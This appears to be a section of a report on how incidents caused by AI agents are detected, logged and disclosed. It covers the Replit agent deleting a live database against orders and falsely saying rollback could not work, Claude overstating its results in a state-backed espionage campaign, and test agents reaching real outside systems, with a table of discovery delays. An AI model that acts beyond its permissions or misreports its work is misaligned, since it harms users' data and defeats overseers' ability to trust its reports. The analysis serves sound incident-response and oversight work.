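Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data, but the feature worked when Lemkin tried it.

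The chat accurately recorded a false statement. The restored database showed that the statement was false, just as the payment company's ledger shows how many refunds order 8841 received. The statement also posed a danger that a false report of success does not. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover, or overwritten the copy while trying to rebuild the database.

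The agent also wrote that it had deleted the data because it panicked, but nobody can tell from that statement what caused the deletion. The main public sources for the case are Lemkin's posts and a response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

Anthropic, a model provider, faced the same difficulty. In its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, it described a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations and succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days or so, traced its extent, closed accounts and notified affected organisations.

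Claude frequently overstated its results to the people directing it. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic's logs could contain all of these claims word for word, and an investigator who counted successes from Claude's messages would still have counted too many.

Later entries in the same log may correct some of the claims, for instance if the attackers' software reported a failed login. Otherwise, the organisation under attack has to check its own systems. The provider may have no other way to find out which claims were true, which is a reason to notify the organisation early even when the provider's evidence is uncertain.

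Outside security specialists criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical details that they could compare with their own logs. Anthropic had an understandable reason to withhold information about an active group and its victims. But the public account of what Claude did, and how much it exaggerated, comes almost entirely from Anthropic, Claude's developer.

### Delays and what caused them

The five cases differ most in what brought the event to light.

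| Case | Records and holders | What revealed the event | Delay | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI: records of the run. Services Australia: the server | OpenAI's review of old runs | Up to 54 days to discovery, then 29 to notice | Why OpenAI's two accounts differ on credentials |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic and Irregular: transcripts and network logs. Three organisations: their own systems | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks to discovery for the earliest incidents, then 3 days to notice | What the models believed about their targets |
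| AISI's tests, 2026 | AISI: transcripts and network monitoring. GitHub: accounts and proposed changes | A network alert | Up to 3 days to discovery; notice to GitHub within about a week | When the agent understood that its actions were real |
| Replit, 2025 | Replit: chat, database and backup. Lemkin: his view of the chat | Lemkin noticed the loss | He was still working on the application | Why the agent deleted the data |
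| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic: model inputs and outputs. About thirty organisations: their own systems | Anthropic detected suspicious use | Time to discovery unclear; notices over about ten days | How many of Claude's claims were true, from the logs alone |

More detailed records did not lead to faster discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic had extensive records of their test runs but took months to discover the incidents, while AISI received an alert with very little detail within three days. AISI was faster because its general security monitoring covered network traffic from its test systems, although it detected the behaviour only after it had happened. The testers then needed transcripts to find out what the agent had done.

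Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI says it is using about 7,000 specialised processors to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Most deployers could not afford a similar search, but they also have far less data to review.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm when one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that this had let the company notify the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If that figure is correct, it is a large improvement on 83 days, but it is a single case that OpenAI chose to mention while being criticized for slowness.

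The time from discovery to notice depends much less on technology. Anthropic took three days, over a weekend, and OpenAI took 29. Both had incomplete information when they gave notice. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, even when it does not fully understand what happened. That seems better, because the affected organisation has its own evidence and may be about to delete it. Some early notices will be wrong, so they should state which facts the sender has checked.

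### What case reports leave out

Anthropic published its findings on 30 July 2026. On 4 August, AISI and a second testing organisation reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

The dates of these reports reflect when people searched for incidents more than when the incidents happened. Anthropic's earliest incidents took place in April but became known only because Anthropic looked for them in July, so the timing of the reports may not reflect a sudden change in how agents behave. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later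 cases make it harder to dismiss the problem as two accidents, but they still don't show how common it is.

No one can calculate a general rate from the published counts either. Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 among 122, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off some of the models' safeguards and set a very hard task. Anthropic's total covers many different tests, and in most of them the agent may have had no reason to look beyond the test environment. Neither figure is much use for estimating the rate for a support agent that handles refunds.

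The cases are also skewed towards break-ins and other dramatic events. Only the Replit case is an ordinary business error, and it became known because the customer had a large audience. A shop that discovers a duplicate refund of 240 dollars will correct its books without publicising the error. Three of the five cases come from tests, where the organisers had good reason to keep complete transcripts. Many companies that use agents for everyday work have no such records, so these cases probably make investigation look easier than it usually is.

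In several of the cases, the main account comes from the organisation whose agent caused the harm. That organisation decides which transcripts to release and how to describe them, although it can still be candid. Anthropic disclosed that a model had continued after recognising a real target, and AISI listed failures in its own monitoring. Both have said they intend to involve METR in independent reviews, and Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one run.

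In the Australian case, the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence after a senator's request. The documents showed that OpenAI's email had gone unnoticed for a day and a half, and that the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government might not have published these details without the request, since neither delay reflects well on it.

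A search that finds nothing is difficult to interpret. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is meaningful evidence, but its strength depends on how well the search could detect such access. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts about the Hugging Face attack left out most of the relevant activity, even though the company knew what it was looking for. A search also can't find anything from before its starting date, and OpenAI's current review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

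The most worrying incidents are those that no record has revealed. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. A review of old transcripts is most likely to turn up unreported incidents, so these cases don't show that victims usually fail to notice, and Hugging Face detected its intruders without OpenAI's help. But the three organisations learned what had happened only because the companies whose agents were involved kept the transcripts and eventually searched them.

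The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome it. Such a rule could make companies report more of the incidents they find, and report them sooner. It would not produce reports from companies that had never searched their transcripts or had already deleted them.
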